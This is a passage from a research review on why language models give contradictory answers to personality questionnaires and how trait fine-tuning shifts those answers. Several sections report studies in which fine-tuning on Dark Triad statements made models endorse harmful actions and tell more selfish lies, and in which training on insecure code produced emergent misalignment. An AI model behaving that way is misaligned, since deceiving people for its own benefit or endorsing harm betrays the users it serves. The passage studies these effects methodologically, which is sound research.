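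If the same thing happens in personality questionnaires, a model should answer a negated item least consistently when it strongly agrees with the plain version. This would be useful to test, but a questionnaire is very different from these tasks. A model that rates "I don't talk a lot" has to choose a point on a fixed scale, whereas these tasks require it to find a different fact.

The most direct questionnaire evidence on the role of negation comes from Meyer and colleagues, who recalculated the correlation between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages using only reverse-keyed items without a negation. The original correlations were between +.61 and +.81, and they changed by between −.03 and +.08, depending on the trait. Models that agreed more with forward-keyed items therefore still agreed more with reverse-keyed ones. Answers to a 30-item impulsiveness questionnaire also fitted the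 general pattern, although only one of its items contains an explicit negation.

Missed negations can't be the main reason for the pattern across the 56 models, because removing the negated items barely changes the correlation. They could still explain particular answers, since a single model could have trouble with only a few of those items.

### Flattering answers

Most Big Five traits have an end that people generally prefer to show, such as being kind, organised or calm. Social desirability bias is the tendency to shift answers toward these qualities. Chat assistants could learn this bias from human text or from training that rewards a pleasant manner.

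A desirability bias moves answers to opposite items in opposite directions. Suppose a model initially averages 3 on both the forward-keyed and the reverse-keyed agreeableness items. The bias raises its agreement with kind statements by one point and lowers its agreement with unkind ones by the same amount, giving averages of 4 and 2. By the formulas in the previous section, the trait estimate T rises from 3 to 4, while the response bias B stays at 0. The model now looks more agreeable and perfectly consistent. Reverse-keyed items can't distinguish this bias from a real trait, since both produce the same answers.

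In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied the number of items per prompt. When that number increased from one to 20, GPT-4's average score rose from 3.00 to 3.74 on extraversion and fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on neuroticism. Scores on all five traits moved toward the end that people prefer, by an average of 0.82 points, or 1.2 standard deviations of human scores.

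A model probably agrees with both because several items together reveal what the test is. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify five randomly chosen items as part of a personality survey with more than 90% accuracy. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey had about the same effect as showing it five items at once, even when it saw only one item.

Salecha and colleagues then tested whether a growing tendency to agree explained the shift. When they rewrote the questionnaire so that every item was reverse-keyed, GPT-4's shift fell from 0.81 to 0.38 points. With only forward-keyed items, the shift was 0.76 points, about the same as on the standard questionnaire.

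If yes-saying had caused the whole effect, scores on the fully reverse-keyed version should have moved in the opposite direction, because agreeing more with those items lowers the trait score. They still moved in the desirable direction, but by 0.38 points instead of 0.76. Response bias adds to the shift in one version and subtracts from it in the other, so the average, 0.57 points, is a rough estimate of the shift without bias. The difference between the two versions may come from a growing tendency to agree, but the reverse-keyed items also contained negations, which could have weakened the effect.

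Desirability and response bias can both affect the same answers. Desirability alone would produce double agreement only where both statements in a pair are flattering. For example, "I start conversations" sounds sociable and "I don't like to draw attention to myself" sounds modest, but they are keyed in opposite directions. A few pairs like this could raise B slightly on one trait. Desirability alone doesn't explain why a model would agree with opposite statements about kindness or anxiety, where one statement is clearly less attractive.

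Desirability, like the idea of a shared assistant character, fits poorly with the midpoint trait estimates of most of the 56 models. It probably matters more for the leading assistants that Shao and colleagues tested, whose shared profile was flattering.

### Reasonable answers to loose opposites

Some apparently contradictory answers are accurate. Kam, Meyer and Sun (2021) illustrate this with height in *Why Do People Agree With Both Regular and Reversed Items?* A person of average height can truthfully reject both "I am tall" and "I am short", and accept both "I am not tall" and "I am not short". In their study of human respondents, the difference between answers to regular and reversed items was largest among people in the middle of the trait's range and shrank toward both ends.

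*Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* adds that few pairs of words are universally recognised opposites like "good" and "bad". The less established a pair is, the more people disagree about whether its members are opposites. The effect of negation can also depend on which word is negated. People tend to take "I am not big" to mean "I am small", but they don't take "I am not small" to mean "I am big".

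Most of the language models that Meyer and colleagues tested had trait estimates near the midpoint, which is consistent with this account. But a model that agrees with everything also gets an estimate near the midpoint.

The details of the answers fit this account less well. A person in the middle should reject both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and accept both only when they are negated. Questionnaires have few negated pairs, so the account can explain some double rejection but doesn't predict agreement with two plain opposites. It also predicts mild answers, because someone who is moderately talkative has little reason to choose 5 for either statement, especially when the scale includes a 3.

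A respondent at any level of a trait can truthfully agree with two items that are only loosely opposed. If such items were the main cause, people should show the same pattern on the same questionnaire, but Sühr and colleagues found that people show it less than GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 do. Loose wording can't explain that gap unless the models interpret the items differently from people.

A model might agree with both statements because each is accurate in a different situation. A person who answers "I talk a lot" can draw on a fairly stable history of behavior, but a chatbot's behavior depends much more on its instructions. It writes at length for one user and gives one-word answers to another, so it could accurately agree both that it talks a lot and that it has little to say. Meyer and colleagues mention this dependence on context as one reason why models may lack human-like dispositions. If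 context does account for some double agreement, a single trait score describes the model badly, and items that specify a situation, such as a first conversation with a stranger, should produce fewer contradictions. This account is harder to apply to exact negations about the same situation, and it doesn't explain why one model accepts both statements across many traits while another rejects both.

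### Items answered in isolation

A model that receives each item in a fresh context can't make its answer consistent with its earlier ones. *Double agreement with reversed items* (1970) mentions a loosely similar idea about people, the psychologist Milton Rokeach's suggestion that double agreement may reflect a weak need for logical consistency rather than acquiescence.

When each item is asked in isolation, the model can't check its answer against earlier ones, but this doesn't push its answers in any direction. Random inconsistencies would largely average out over a long questionnaire, so a large, stable lean in one direction must have another cause.

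Models can also be quite consistent when they answer questions in isolation. Besides the yes/no questions, Huang had the models rate the acceptability of the same actions in 24 formats, each in a fresh context. The formats differed in scale, wording and whether the question was about acceptability or unacceptability. A model's estimated position on a dilemma typically varied by only 0.14 on a scale from −1 to +1. A model that has a definite position can apparently reproduce it without its earlier answers in context.

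The best test is to compare asking each item in a fresh context with asking them all in a single conversation. In the persona experiment by Sühr and colleagues, GPT-4 still separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items only to a limited degree in a single conversation, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 still didn't match the human pattern. In a third setting, the researchers gave the models no persona, fixed the answer to the first item, and let them continue from there. GPT-4 then separated the two kinds of item even less, so seeing its earlier answers did not make up for the missing persona.

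The link between keying and reliability that Meyer and colleagues found also held in both settings. In a stricter version, which covered the risk-preference instruments, the researchers gave the models real people's recorded answers to the earlier items and had them continue from there. The link remained even with a human pattern of answers to follow. The researchers tested proprietary models only in fresh contexts, so these comparisons cover only open-weight models. The strongest current models may make better use of their earlier answers.

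A shared conversation makes answers more repeatable. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven models a 120-item questionnaire three times under various changes to the prompt. When they changed the order of the answer options, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer all three times on 45% of items in fresh contexts and on 91% in a single conversation. The gain was much smaller for some models, and Llama 3.1 8B became less repeatable when the instructions changed. Repeatable answers can also be logically inconsistent, as when a model agrees with both "I talk a lot" and "I keep in the background" in every run. Sandhan and colleagues note that the conversation history doesn't guarantee logical consistency.

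The conversation history can also create a response bias. In another experiment, Sandhan and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with the neutral option, which the models normally chose for only two or three of the 120 items. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo then chose it for about 30 to 35 items, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it for all 120. A model that copies its earlier answers this readily could agree with a few early items and then go on agreeing with the rest, including the reverse-keyed ones.

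Asking the items in a single conversation gives the model a chance to be consistent, but it also gives the model a pattern to copy and, as Salecha and colleagues found, makes the purpose of the test easier to recognise. A smaller contradiction in one conversation therefore wouldn't by itself show that the model had a more stable trait.

### Which causes remain

Missed negations and asking each item separately have the least support as general explanations, because the contradiction persists without negated items and within a single conversation, at least in the open-weight models. Social desirability clearly affects some models' scores, but it mostly produces consistent answers. A model can reasonably agree with two statements that are only loosely opposed, which probably explains some individual pairs but not a strong lean toward agreement across several traits.

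Response bias is therefore the best description of the general pattern, but its cause is still unclear. B would rise in a standard questionnaire if a model tended to choose high numbers, the word "agree" or a particular position in the list, or to affirm any statement. It might also rise if the model imagined a different situation for each item. The studies of personality questionnaires don't yet separate these possibilities, and Huang's results suggest that the cause will differ between models.

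Testing models on the four statements in the table at the start of this section would help, particularly if half the items used a reversed answer scale. Shu and colleagues ran a similar test in 2023 with an original statement, a negated version and a rephrased opposite, but did not include a negated opposite, and most of their models are now obsolete. Repeating the test with items that specify a situation would also show how much of the double agreement arises because both statements are true of the model at different times.

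## What does trait fine-tuning do to answers on reverse-keyed items?

Trait fine-tuning can raise a trait score by changing the trait estimate T, the response bias B, or both. A rise in B alone raises the score on any scale with more forward-keyed than reverse-keyed items.

A general rise in agreement doesn't easily explain most of the published results. But some scores from a smaller model look as if it gave every item the same answer, and training on material unrelated to personality can also change how a model uses the answer scale.

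### What the training answers reward

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on forty statements that an extravert would accept, each paired with the answer "strongly agree". The model could fit these examples perfectly either by answering as an extravert would or by answering "strongly agree" to everything. Fine-tuning makes the training answers more probable, and both behaviors give those answers a probability near 1, so the examples don't favor the extraverted one. Fine-tuning may even produce blanket agreement more easily, because that answer doesn't depend on what the statement means.

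Now suppose that half the statements are reverse-keyed and paired with the answer "strongly disagree". A model that ignores the statement can do no better than give each answer a probability of 50%. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) at the word that decides the answer. A model that tells the two kinds of statement apart can bring that loss close to zero, so training pushes the model to use the statement.

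An uneven split between agree and disagree answers gives weaker protection against the model learning to ignore the statement. If 80% of the answers are "strongly agree", a model that ignores the statement can reach a loss of about 0.50 by favoring agreement.

Even a perfect split only removes the reward for favoring one answer, so a model can still learn other shortcuts. For instance, if the reverse-keyed statements often contain "not" or "never", the model can lower its loss by disagreeing with negated statements and agreeing with the rest.

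### Training on questionnaires about dark traits

Lulla and colleagues took their training data for the three "Dark Triad" traits from existing questionnaires, using 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism (grandiosity and a need for admiration) and 64 for psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). In each set, half the answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree".

They started from seven models: four versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two Gemini Flash models and Llama 3.3 70B. From each they made four "dark" versions, one for each trait and one for all three together. They also made four "light" versions, using the same statements with the opposite answers. This gave 56 fine-tuned models. For the GPT models, they had to drop 20 psychopathy statements that violated OpenAI's usage policies, which may have made the split uneven.

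The main test was the Short Dark Triad (SD3), which has nine items per trait, none of which appear in the training data. The answer format also differed from training, since the models had to give a number from 1 to 5. Each model took the test five times.

All four kinds of dark model scored well above the untrained models on all three traits. The light models went the other way. They averaged 1.89 over the whole test, while the untrained models' three subscale scores average 2.51. (The paper gives 2.73 for the untrained models' overall score, but that is also its figure for Machiavellianism alone and is probably a slip.)

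### Could yes-saying explain the dark scores?

Every kind of dark model scored highest on Machiavellianism, including the models trained only on narcissism or only on psychopathy. Lulla and colleagues suggest that Machiavellianism may be a default strategic profile in language models. The pattern may instead result from how the SD3 items are keyed.

Under the usual SD3 key, which the paper doesn't reprint, none of the nine Machiavellianism items are reverse-keyed, but two of the nine psychopathy items and three of the nine narcissism items are. A bias of B toward agreeing therefore raises the Machiavellianism score by B, the psychopathy score by five ninths of B and the narcissism score by a third of B, so yes-saying alone would make Machiavellianism the highest of the three scores.

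The table compares the actual scores with those of a hypothetical yes-sayer that has the same Machiavellianism score but leans neither way on any trait (T = 3).

| Training | Machiavellianism | Psychopathy | Narcissism | Psychopathy from yes-saying alone | Narcissism from yes-saying alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.16 | 2.65 | – | – |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.86 | 3.60 | 3.68 | 3.41 |
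| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.58 | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.32 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.36 | 3.69 | 3.45 | 3.27 |
| All three | 3.99 | 3.57 | 3.76 | 3.55 | 3.33 |

The yes-sayer's scores are sometimes close to the real ones. For the models trained on psychopathy, they are within about 0.1, so a reader who had only that row couldn't tell a psychopathic model from one that mildly agrees with everything.

Other parts of the table fit yes-saying less well. The models trained on narcissism statements, alone or with the rest, scored about 0.4 higher on narcissism than the yes-sayer would. The gap was only 0.1 to 0.2 for the other two groups. Training on narcissism statements therefore seems to have raised narcissism scores in particular, but this evidence is only suggestive because scores varied widely between models and runs (standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.3).

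The untrained models already scored slightly higher on Machiavellianism than on the other traits, so the ranking after training needs no special explanation. If training had simply added a bias toward agreement to the original profile, Machiavellianism should have risen almost twice as much as psychopathy. Instead, psychopathy rose most in all four groups. In the models trained on Machiavellianism, for example, it rose by 1.70 points, while Machiavellianism rose by 1.49. Yes-saying could explain this only if training also erased the untrained models' strong tendency to reject psychopathic statements.

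The light models are the best evidence against a general lean. They were trained on the same statements in the same format, with the same even split between answers. If that procedure made models agree with everything, the light models' scores should have risen as well. A model with neutral traits would need a B of about −1.8, close to marking 1 on every item, to get an overall score of 1.89 from bias alone. It is hard to see why one evenly split set of answers would make models agree with everything while the reversed set made them disagree with nearly everything, so something about the statements themselves must have guided the answers.

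### The negation cue in the training data

A model could learn to choose between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" using negation as a cue instead of the trait. Lulla and colleagues modified some of the original statements to get an even split between the two answers, and many of the statements paired with "strongly disagree" are negated, such as "I am not willing to sabotage the efforts of other people". Across the three sets, 34 of the 70 statements paired with "strongly disagree" contain "not", "never" or a contraction like "don't", compared with 6 of the 70 paired with "strongly agree".

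A dark model could therefore get 98 of the 140 training answers right, or 70%, by disagreeing with negated statements and agreeing with the rest. This rule would get 75% of the psychopathy statements right. The light models could learn the reverse rule, agreeing with negated statements and disagreeing with the rest.

On a test made up mostly of plain, forward-keyed statements, such as the SD3, these two rules would give the dark models high scores and the light models low ones. So the light models rule out a general lean but not this shortcut. The shortcut gets 30% of the training answers wrong, so training would push a capable model toward a better rule. But balancing a training set by negating forward-keyed statements replaces one cue with another. Researchers could avoid this by using antonyms for some of the reversals and adding negated statements that call for agreement.

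The models also took the 36-item Affective and Cognitive Measure of Empathy (ACME). One of its three subscales, affective dissonance, concerns pleasure in other people's suffering, and a higher score means more empathy. Untrained models averaged 4.64, and those trained on Machiavellianism averaged 2.39. If every item on the subscale describes such pleasure, average raw agreement rose from 1.36 to 3.61. A general tendency to agree with items, whatever their content, would also raise agreement and lower the score.

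The same Machiavellian models scored 3.63 on the cognitive empathy subscale, which is about reading other people's emotions, compared with 3.62 before training. This is partial evidence against a strong lean toward agreement, which should have changed the score unless the subscale has about as many reverse-keyed items as forward-keyed ones.

### Moral dilemmas and lies

Lulla and colleagues also gave the models tasks that don't ask about personality. In twenty moral dilemmas, a model had to say whether someone should take a harmful action. In half of the dilemmas, called "incongruent", the harm would bring about a greater good. In the other half, called "congruent", both the action's consequences and a rule against harm count against it.

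Models trained on all three dark traits endorsed harm in 71.9% of incongruent dilemmas, up from 49.6% before training, and in 44.3% of congruent ones, up from 22.3%. These are large changes on a task very different from the training data. But a "yes" meant endorsing harm in every dilemma, so the set has no equivalent of a reverse-keyed item. Both rates rose by about 22 percentage points, which would be equally consistent with the models becoming more callous regardless of circumstances or more willing to approve any proposed action.

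The models trained only on Machiavellianism changed more in the congruent dilemmas (22.3% to 54.0%) than in the incongruent ones (49.6% to 71.2%). Lulla and colleagues describe this as moral flexibility. But the gap between the two kinds of dilemma shrank from 27 points to 17, so whether the harm had a justification seems to have affected these models' answers less after training, which isn't what one would expect from a calculating strategist.

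The deception task had three scenarios in which lying would benefit the model at someone else's expense, and three in which honesty would help the other person. After training on all three traits, the average number of selfish lies rose from 1.03 to 1.44 out of three, while the average number of helpful honest answers barely changed, from 2.41 to 2.31. The narcissistic models changed most, with 1.62 lies and 1.81 honest answers. If "yes" meant lying in the first set of scenarios and telling the truth in the second, a lean toward "yes" would have raised both numbers, but they moved in opposite directions. This is the one behavioral result that is hard to explain by a general lean, but it comes from only six scenarios.

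Two problems make all these results harder to interpret. First, the system prompt described the model as trained to simulate personality profiles and told it to reflect the traits in its earlier examples, so some of the change may be role-play that the training made more specific. Second, the researchers report that the fine-tuned models became worse at following instructions in general because they had overfitted to the short replies in the training data.

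### How much double agreement a high score allows

A very high or very low trait score limits how often a model can contradict itself, even when a study doesn't publish the raw answers. Call the score S. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, then

S = (1 − p)Rf + p(6 − Rr)

The forward-keyed average Rf can't exceed 5, so a high S forces the reverse-keyed average Rr down:

Rr ≤ 1 + (5 − S)/p

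On a balanced scale, where p is 0.5, a score of 4.9 means that raw answers to reverse-keyed items average at most 1.2. An average that low also limits how many reverse-keyed items the model can agree with, since each answer of 4 or 5 is at least three points above the minimum of 1.

| Score on a balanced scale | Highest possible average on reverse-keyed items | Largest share of reverse-keyed items the model can agree with |
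|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 4.9 | 1.2 | 7% |
| 4.5 | 2.0 | 33% |
| 4.0 | 3.0 | 67% |
| 3.5 | 4.0 | 100% |

The limit weakens quickly as the score falls. A score of 4.9 rules out widespread double agreement, but a model can score 4.0, which many readers would also call high, while agreeing with two thirds of the reverse-keyed items.

BIG5-CHAT, a 2024 dialogue dataset by Li and colleagues, provides scores high enough to be useful here. Its training examples are conversational replies, not questionnaire answers, so they don't directly reward agreement. For example, after getting help from a friend, the highly extraverted speaker suggests a drink to celebrate, while the introverted one wants to go back to their room and rest.

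Li and colleagues trained two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the example replies. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favor replies that show the requested level of the trait over replies that show the opposite level. With either method, the 70-billion-parameter model's average score across the five traits on the 120-item IPIP-NEO was 4.9 when it was supposed to be high in them and 1.2 when it was supposed to be low.

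This version of the test isn't balanced on every trait. In the usual key, reverse-keyed items make up a quarter of the extraversion scale and about 70% of the agreeableness scale. Even so, after supervised fine-tuning each "high" score was 4.9 or 5.0, so the average answer to reverse-keyed items could be at most 1.0 to about 1.3, depending on the trait. Because the published scores are rounded, these limits could be slightly higher.

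All of this assumes that the researchers recoded the reverse-keyed answers. If they didn't, a score of 5.0 would mean that the model agreed with everything. They probably did, because the untrained 70-billion-parameter model scored 4.6 for agreeableness on the BFI-44, where four of the nine agreeableness items are reverse-keyed. Without recoding, the model must have averaged at least 4.1 on statements about being rude or quarrelsome, which would be very odd for a chat assistant whose other scores look ordinary.

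Widespread double agreement is therefore almost impossible in these results, but fine-tuning contributed only a little to this. Li and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models with prompts that named the trait and the level, as in training. With a similar prompt, the model already scored 4.9 for "high" and 1.4 for "low" before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered the "low" scores by about 0.2 points and left the "high" scores unchanged. The results don't show how the fine-tuned models would have answered if the prompt hadn't named a trait and level.

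### Where the smaller model's scores look like uniform answers

The 8-billion-parameter model did worse. After DPO training, it scored 3.8 on neuroticism when the prompt asked for a high level and 3.7 when it asked for a low one. Prompting alone separated the two levels much better, at 4.2 and 2.6. This failure is not visible in the averages across the five traits (4.7 and 2.3).

In the usual key, seven of the 24 neuroticism items on this test are reverse-keyed, so a model that answers 5 to everything scores 3.83. Both results are close to that figure. The model may have been agreeing with nearly every neuroticism statement, whether it described calm or anxiety, whichever level it was prompted to show.

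The BFI-44 results contain similar coincidences. Its extraversion and neuroticism scales each have eight items, three of them reverse-keyed, so a respondent who always answers 5 scores exactly 3.5 and one who always answers 1 scores exactly 2.5. The DPO model scored 3.5 for high neuroticism and 2.5 for low extraversion, and the model with supervised fine-tuning scored 2.5 for low neuroticism. All three scores varied by less than 0.05 over five runs, as one would expect from a model that repeats one number.

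A neuroticism score of 3.5 looks like a modest success at making a model anxious, but on this scale a model that says yes to every item also scores 3.5. Mixed answers can average 3.5 or 2.5 too, so only the raw answers could show whether the model was simply saying yes.

Li and colleagues also used a classifier to judge the traits in the models' replies to new social situations. DPO did significantly better than supervised fine-tuning and prompting, which did about equally well. The two training methods had nearly the same questionnaire scores in the larger model, so consistent answers were a poor guide to which method would make the traits show more strongly in conversation.

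### When less variable answers are not a good sign

*Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (Rajput, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning makes questionnaire answers less variable. The study trained five models on about 2,100 personal essays whose writers had taken a Big Five test. Each essay was labeled high or low on each of the five traits, which gives 32 possible profiles. The models learned to write an essay in the style of a given profile, then answered IPIP-NEO items as one of those profiles.

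The variability of the answers fell by roughly 15% to 33% after fine-tuning. For Llama 3.2 3B, it fell from 1.86 to 1.40 with one version of the prompt. Rajput and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models more reliable subjects for personality tests.

Lower variability could also come from more uniform answering. The researchers calculated variability over the 32 profiles, half of which are high on any given trait. A model that played every profile perfectly would give an item a 5 for one half and a 1 for the other, which is the most variability the scale allows, while a model that gave the same answer every time would have none. If so, fine-tuning moved the models further from playing the profiles perfectly.

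The accuracy results support the less favorable interpretation. Rajput and colleagues counted how many of the 32 profiles each model reproduced on all five traits at once. The highest count among the standard models was three, which Gemma 7B reached before any fine-tuning. After training on essays alone, its count fell to two or one, depending on the method. Versions without safety restrictions also reproduced at most three profiles.

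Many of the fine-tuned models matched exactly one of the 32 profiles. That count is especially uninformative, because a model that gives the same answers whatever profile is requested always produces the same set of five traits, and so also matches exactly one.

Matching all five traits is a demanding standard, though. A model that got each trait right 62% of the time, independently of the others, would match about three profiles out of 32. The result therefore doesn't rule out a small effect on single traits, and Rajput and colleagues report single-trait accuracy close to that of earlier studies.

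The prompts were well suited to studying response bias. In one version, 1 meant "very much like me" and 5 meant "not like me at all", while the other two used words or letters. A model that tends to choose high numbers would reject statements in the first version, and a model that tends to agree would accept them in all three. But the results can't show which of these habits the training strengthened or weakened, because variability doesn't show which way answers shifted and the results don't separate forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items.

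### Training can change the response style itself

Two other studies show more directly that training can change how a model uses an answer scale, though neither was designed to instill a Big Five trait.

In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) compared 67 models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. They used their own 48-item questionnaire, the Pinocchio Inventory. One of its two scales covers experiences that assistants usually deny, such as distress and loss of control, and the other covers experiences they are usually free to claim, such as warmth and a sense of meaning.

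Each scale has 24 items, only four of which are reverse-keyed. If post-training makes a model more inclined to agree with items (acquiescence), about two thirds of that increase carries over to each score, and the two will seem to rise together. The researchers estimated acquiescence from two pairs of opposites, one of which was about being nervous and being calm. Changes on the two scales correlated at .26 across the 67 models. After the researchers controlled for changes in acquiescence, the correlation was −.03.

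So post-training appears to have shifted acquiescence by different amounts in different models, and this produced a link between two otherwise unrelated changes. The evidence is limited because the acquiescence index has only four items. Some of the shift may also come from the response format, since the untrained models could respond only with a number on the scale, while most of the assistants answered freely in a chat.

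Yes-saying doesn't explain all of the change. Warmth scores rose by an average of .20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they rose in 62 of the 67 models. Distress scores rose by an average of only .04. More yes-saying should have raised both about equally, unless post-training also taught the models to deny distress, as Plisiecki and colleagues believe it did in the larger ones.

The second study is about extreme answers. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. Earlier work had shown that such narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. They then had the model answer the BFI-44 as 100 different characters, ten times per item.

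Training on insecure code raised the share of answers that were a 1 or a 5 from 29.8% to 60.4%, while training on secure code left it almost unchanged at 27.1%. On a questionnaire about moral values, however, secure code also raised the share of extreme answers, from 19% to 48%, and insecure code raised it to 73%. None of the training data contained personality statements or agreement scales.

Extreme answering, which is distinct from yes-saying, can magnify both a trait score and a yes-saying bias. Suppose a model averages 3.6 on forward-keyed extraversion items and 2.8 on reverse-keyed ones, giving a trait estimate of 3.4 and a bias of 0.2. If training doubles every answer's distance from the midpoint of 3, the averages become 4.2 and 2.6, the trait estimate rises to 3.8, and the bias rises to 0.4. The model looks more extraverted, although it leans the same way on every item as before.

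This matters for the Dark Triad results because every training answer there began with "strongly". Extreme answering can't explain the change in the dark models, whose scores moved from below the midpoint to above it. It could explain much of the change in the light models, whose scores started below the midpoint and moved further down, as they would if the models gave their untrained answers more emphatically.

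Fine-tuning on insecure code also made GPT-4o less consistent. On the moral questionnaire, Costa and Vicente asked each character the same question ten times, and in 109 of 3,000 cases the highest and lowest answers were at least four points apart on a six-point scale. This never happened before the fine-tuning. Their measures of consistency give the same result whether or not an item is reversed, so these measures can't detect double agreement.

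None of these five studies publishes separate raw averages for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items before and after training. The researchers could calculate them from the answers they already collected and the scoring key for each questionnaire.

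## Does contradiction after fine-tuning show that only keywords were learned?

If a model fine-tuned to be extraverted agrees with both "I talk a lot" and "I don't talk a lot", one possible explanation is that it learned only to agree with sentences about talking and parties. It would then agree with "I don't talk a lot" because that sentence is also about talking, even though an extravert would disagree with it.

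An extravert would reject "I don't talk a lot", but the model accepted it after fine-tuning. The model might agree with every statement, or it might have already accepted this one before fine-tuning. It might also have become more extraverted but mishandled the negation. A researcher has to rule out these explanations before concluding that the model learned only keywords.

### What each explanation predicts

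The explanations predict different changes on different kinds of item. The table shows the change in raw agreement, before recoding, that each explanation predicts when researchers train a model only on examples of high extraversion. These predictions are original reasoning, not published results.

| Account | Forward-keyed: "I talk a lot" | Negated: "I don't talk a lot" | Antonym: "I keep in the background" | Paraphrase: "By the end of a train ride I know my neighbor's life story" | Other trait: "I worry about things" |
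|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-saying | rises | rises | rises | rises | rises |
| Keyword matching | rises | rises | no change | no change | no change |
| Memorised statements | rises | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| Coherent change | rises | falls | falls | rises | no change |

Keyword matching here means agreeing with statements that contain words common in the training examples, such as "talk" or "party". The row for memorised statements covers the case where "I talk a lot" was a training example. The paraphrase describes a sociable person without the words questionnaires usually use to describe one.

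All four accounts predict more agreement with "I talk a lot", so a higher score on forward-keyed items can't distinguish them. If agreement with "I don't talk a lot" also rises, that fits keyword matching and yes-saying equally well. More agreement with "I keep in the background" counts against keyword matching, because the statement has no obvious keyword. Ready-made questionnaires contain many antonym items like this one, so much of the agreement that researchers find with both forward- and reverse-keyed items is poor evidence for keyword learning.

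A real model may combine several of these effects. Let t be the change in the trait, b the change in response bias and k the extra agreement produced by keywords. If the effects simply add up, and memorised statements play no part, agreement changes as follows:

Forward-keyed: t + b + k

Negated: −t + b + k

Antonym: −t + b

Paraphrase: t + b

Other trait: b

The change on negated items minus the change on antonym items then gives k, the keyword effect. The change on paraphrases minus the change on the other trait gives t. The next table shows two made-up models that both averaged 3 on every kind of item before training.

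| After training | Forward-keyed | Negated | Antonym | Paraphrase | Other trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly yes-saying (t = 0.4, b = 1.4, k = 0) | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Mostly keywords (t = 0.4, b = 0, k = 1.4) | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The two models give the same answers as each other to the forward-keyed and negated items, so a researcher who tested only those would report double agreement for both. The other three columns show that one model now agrees with almost anything, while the other responds to particular words. Both have also become slightly more extraverted, which the double agreement hides.

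In practice the estimates would be rougher, because answers can't go above 5 and "I keep in the background" isn't an exact negation of "I talk a lot." Researchers would need many items of each kind, preferably with negated and antonym versions of the same statements.

The other trait needs to be chosen carefully, because training on one trait can cause a real change in another. When Lulla and colleagues trained models on a single dark trait, scores for all three dark traits rose. A trait with little connection to the target is a better choice. Using that trait's bias estimate B instead of single items also helps, since a real change in the trait should barely affect B.

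### Contradictions that were there before training

Meyer and colleagues found that inconsistent answers were common among the 56 models they tested, none of which had received trait fine-tuning for the study. Five models, including Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Ministral 8B, gave the same answer to all 300 items. If a researcher fine-tuned one of these five and then found double agreement, the pattern might predate the fine-tuning.

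A model's answers can also change coherently during training and still contradict each other, if they did so beforehand. For example, on a five-point agreement scale, a model might answer 5 to both "I talk a lot" and "I keep in the background" before training, and 5 and 4 afterwards. Someone who saw only the later answers would call the training shallow, because the model still agrees with both statements. But the first answer was already at the maximum, and the second moved in the direction expected of a more extraverted model, which suggests that the training was not shallow.

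A comparison with the model before fine-tuning is therefore necessary but not quite sufficient, because fine-tuning can disturb questionnaire answers regardless of the training content. In Costa and Vicente's experiment, the stability of GPT-4o's answers to the BFI-44 fell by 77% after training on insecure code and by 57% after training on secure code, which was meant to be the harmless control.

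A trait fine-tuning study could control for this by training a second copy of the model on material without the trait. If the trait examples are questionnaire statements, the control could use the same answer format with statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain". Any new double agreement that also appears in the control probably comes from the format or from fine-tuning in general rather than from words about extraversion.

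### Copying from the questionnaire

The concern that a model might copy from the test appears in early work on the subject. In 2022, Caron and Srivastava tried to shift the personalities of BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, by showing them questionnaire items. They turned each item into a sentence with a gap, such as "I am ... the life of the party", and the model filled the gap with "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" or "always".

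Before the model answered the ten items for a trait, its context included one of those items already completed with one of five adverbs, for example "I am always the life of the party". This gave 50 contexts per trait. The trait scores tended to move in the expected direction, with a correlation between expected and observed change of .40 for BERT and .54 for GPT-2.

The item shown as context was also one of the ten the model then answered, so a model could raise its score by copying "always" from the context. Caron and Srivastava pointed out this weakness and repeated the analysis using the model's original answer to that item. The correlations fell to .25 and .40 but remained statistically significant. The two sets of correlations aren't directly comparable, because the correction also removes any real change on that item.

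The correction would not detect a model that copied "always" into all ten answers. On a scale with mostly forward-keyed items, this would raise the trait score whichever item was used as context, so the result would look right after a forward-keyed item and wrong after a reverse-keyed one. Caron and Srivastava found that some contexts moved scores in the wrong direction, and they suggest that the models had trouble with double negatives such as "I never don't like to draw attention to myself". Copying could also have produced some of these reversals, especially for agreeableness and openness, whose scales are mostly forward-keyed.

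These experiments used prompts, but fine-tuning has the same kind of problem if the test repeats statements from the training data. Testing on a different questionnaire helps, but good results on new forward-keyed statements rule out only memorisation. A model that agrees with statements regardless of their content, or that matches keywords, would also do well on them.

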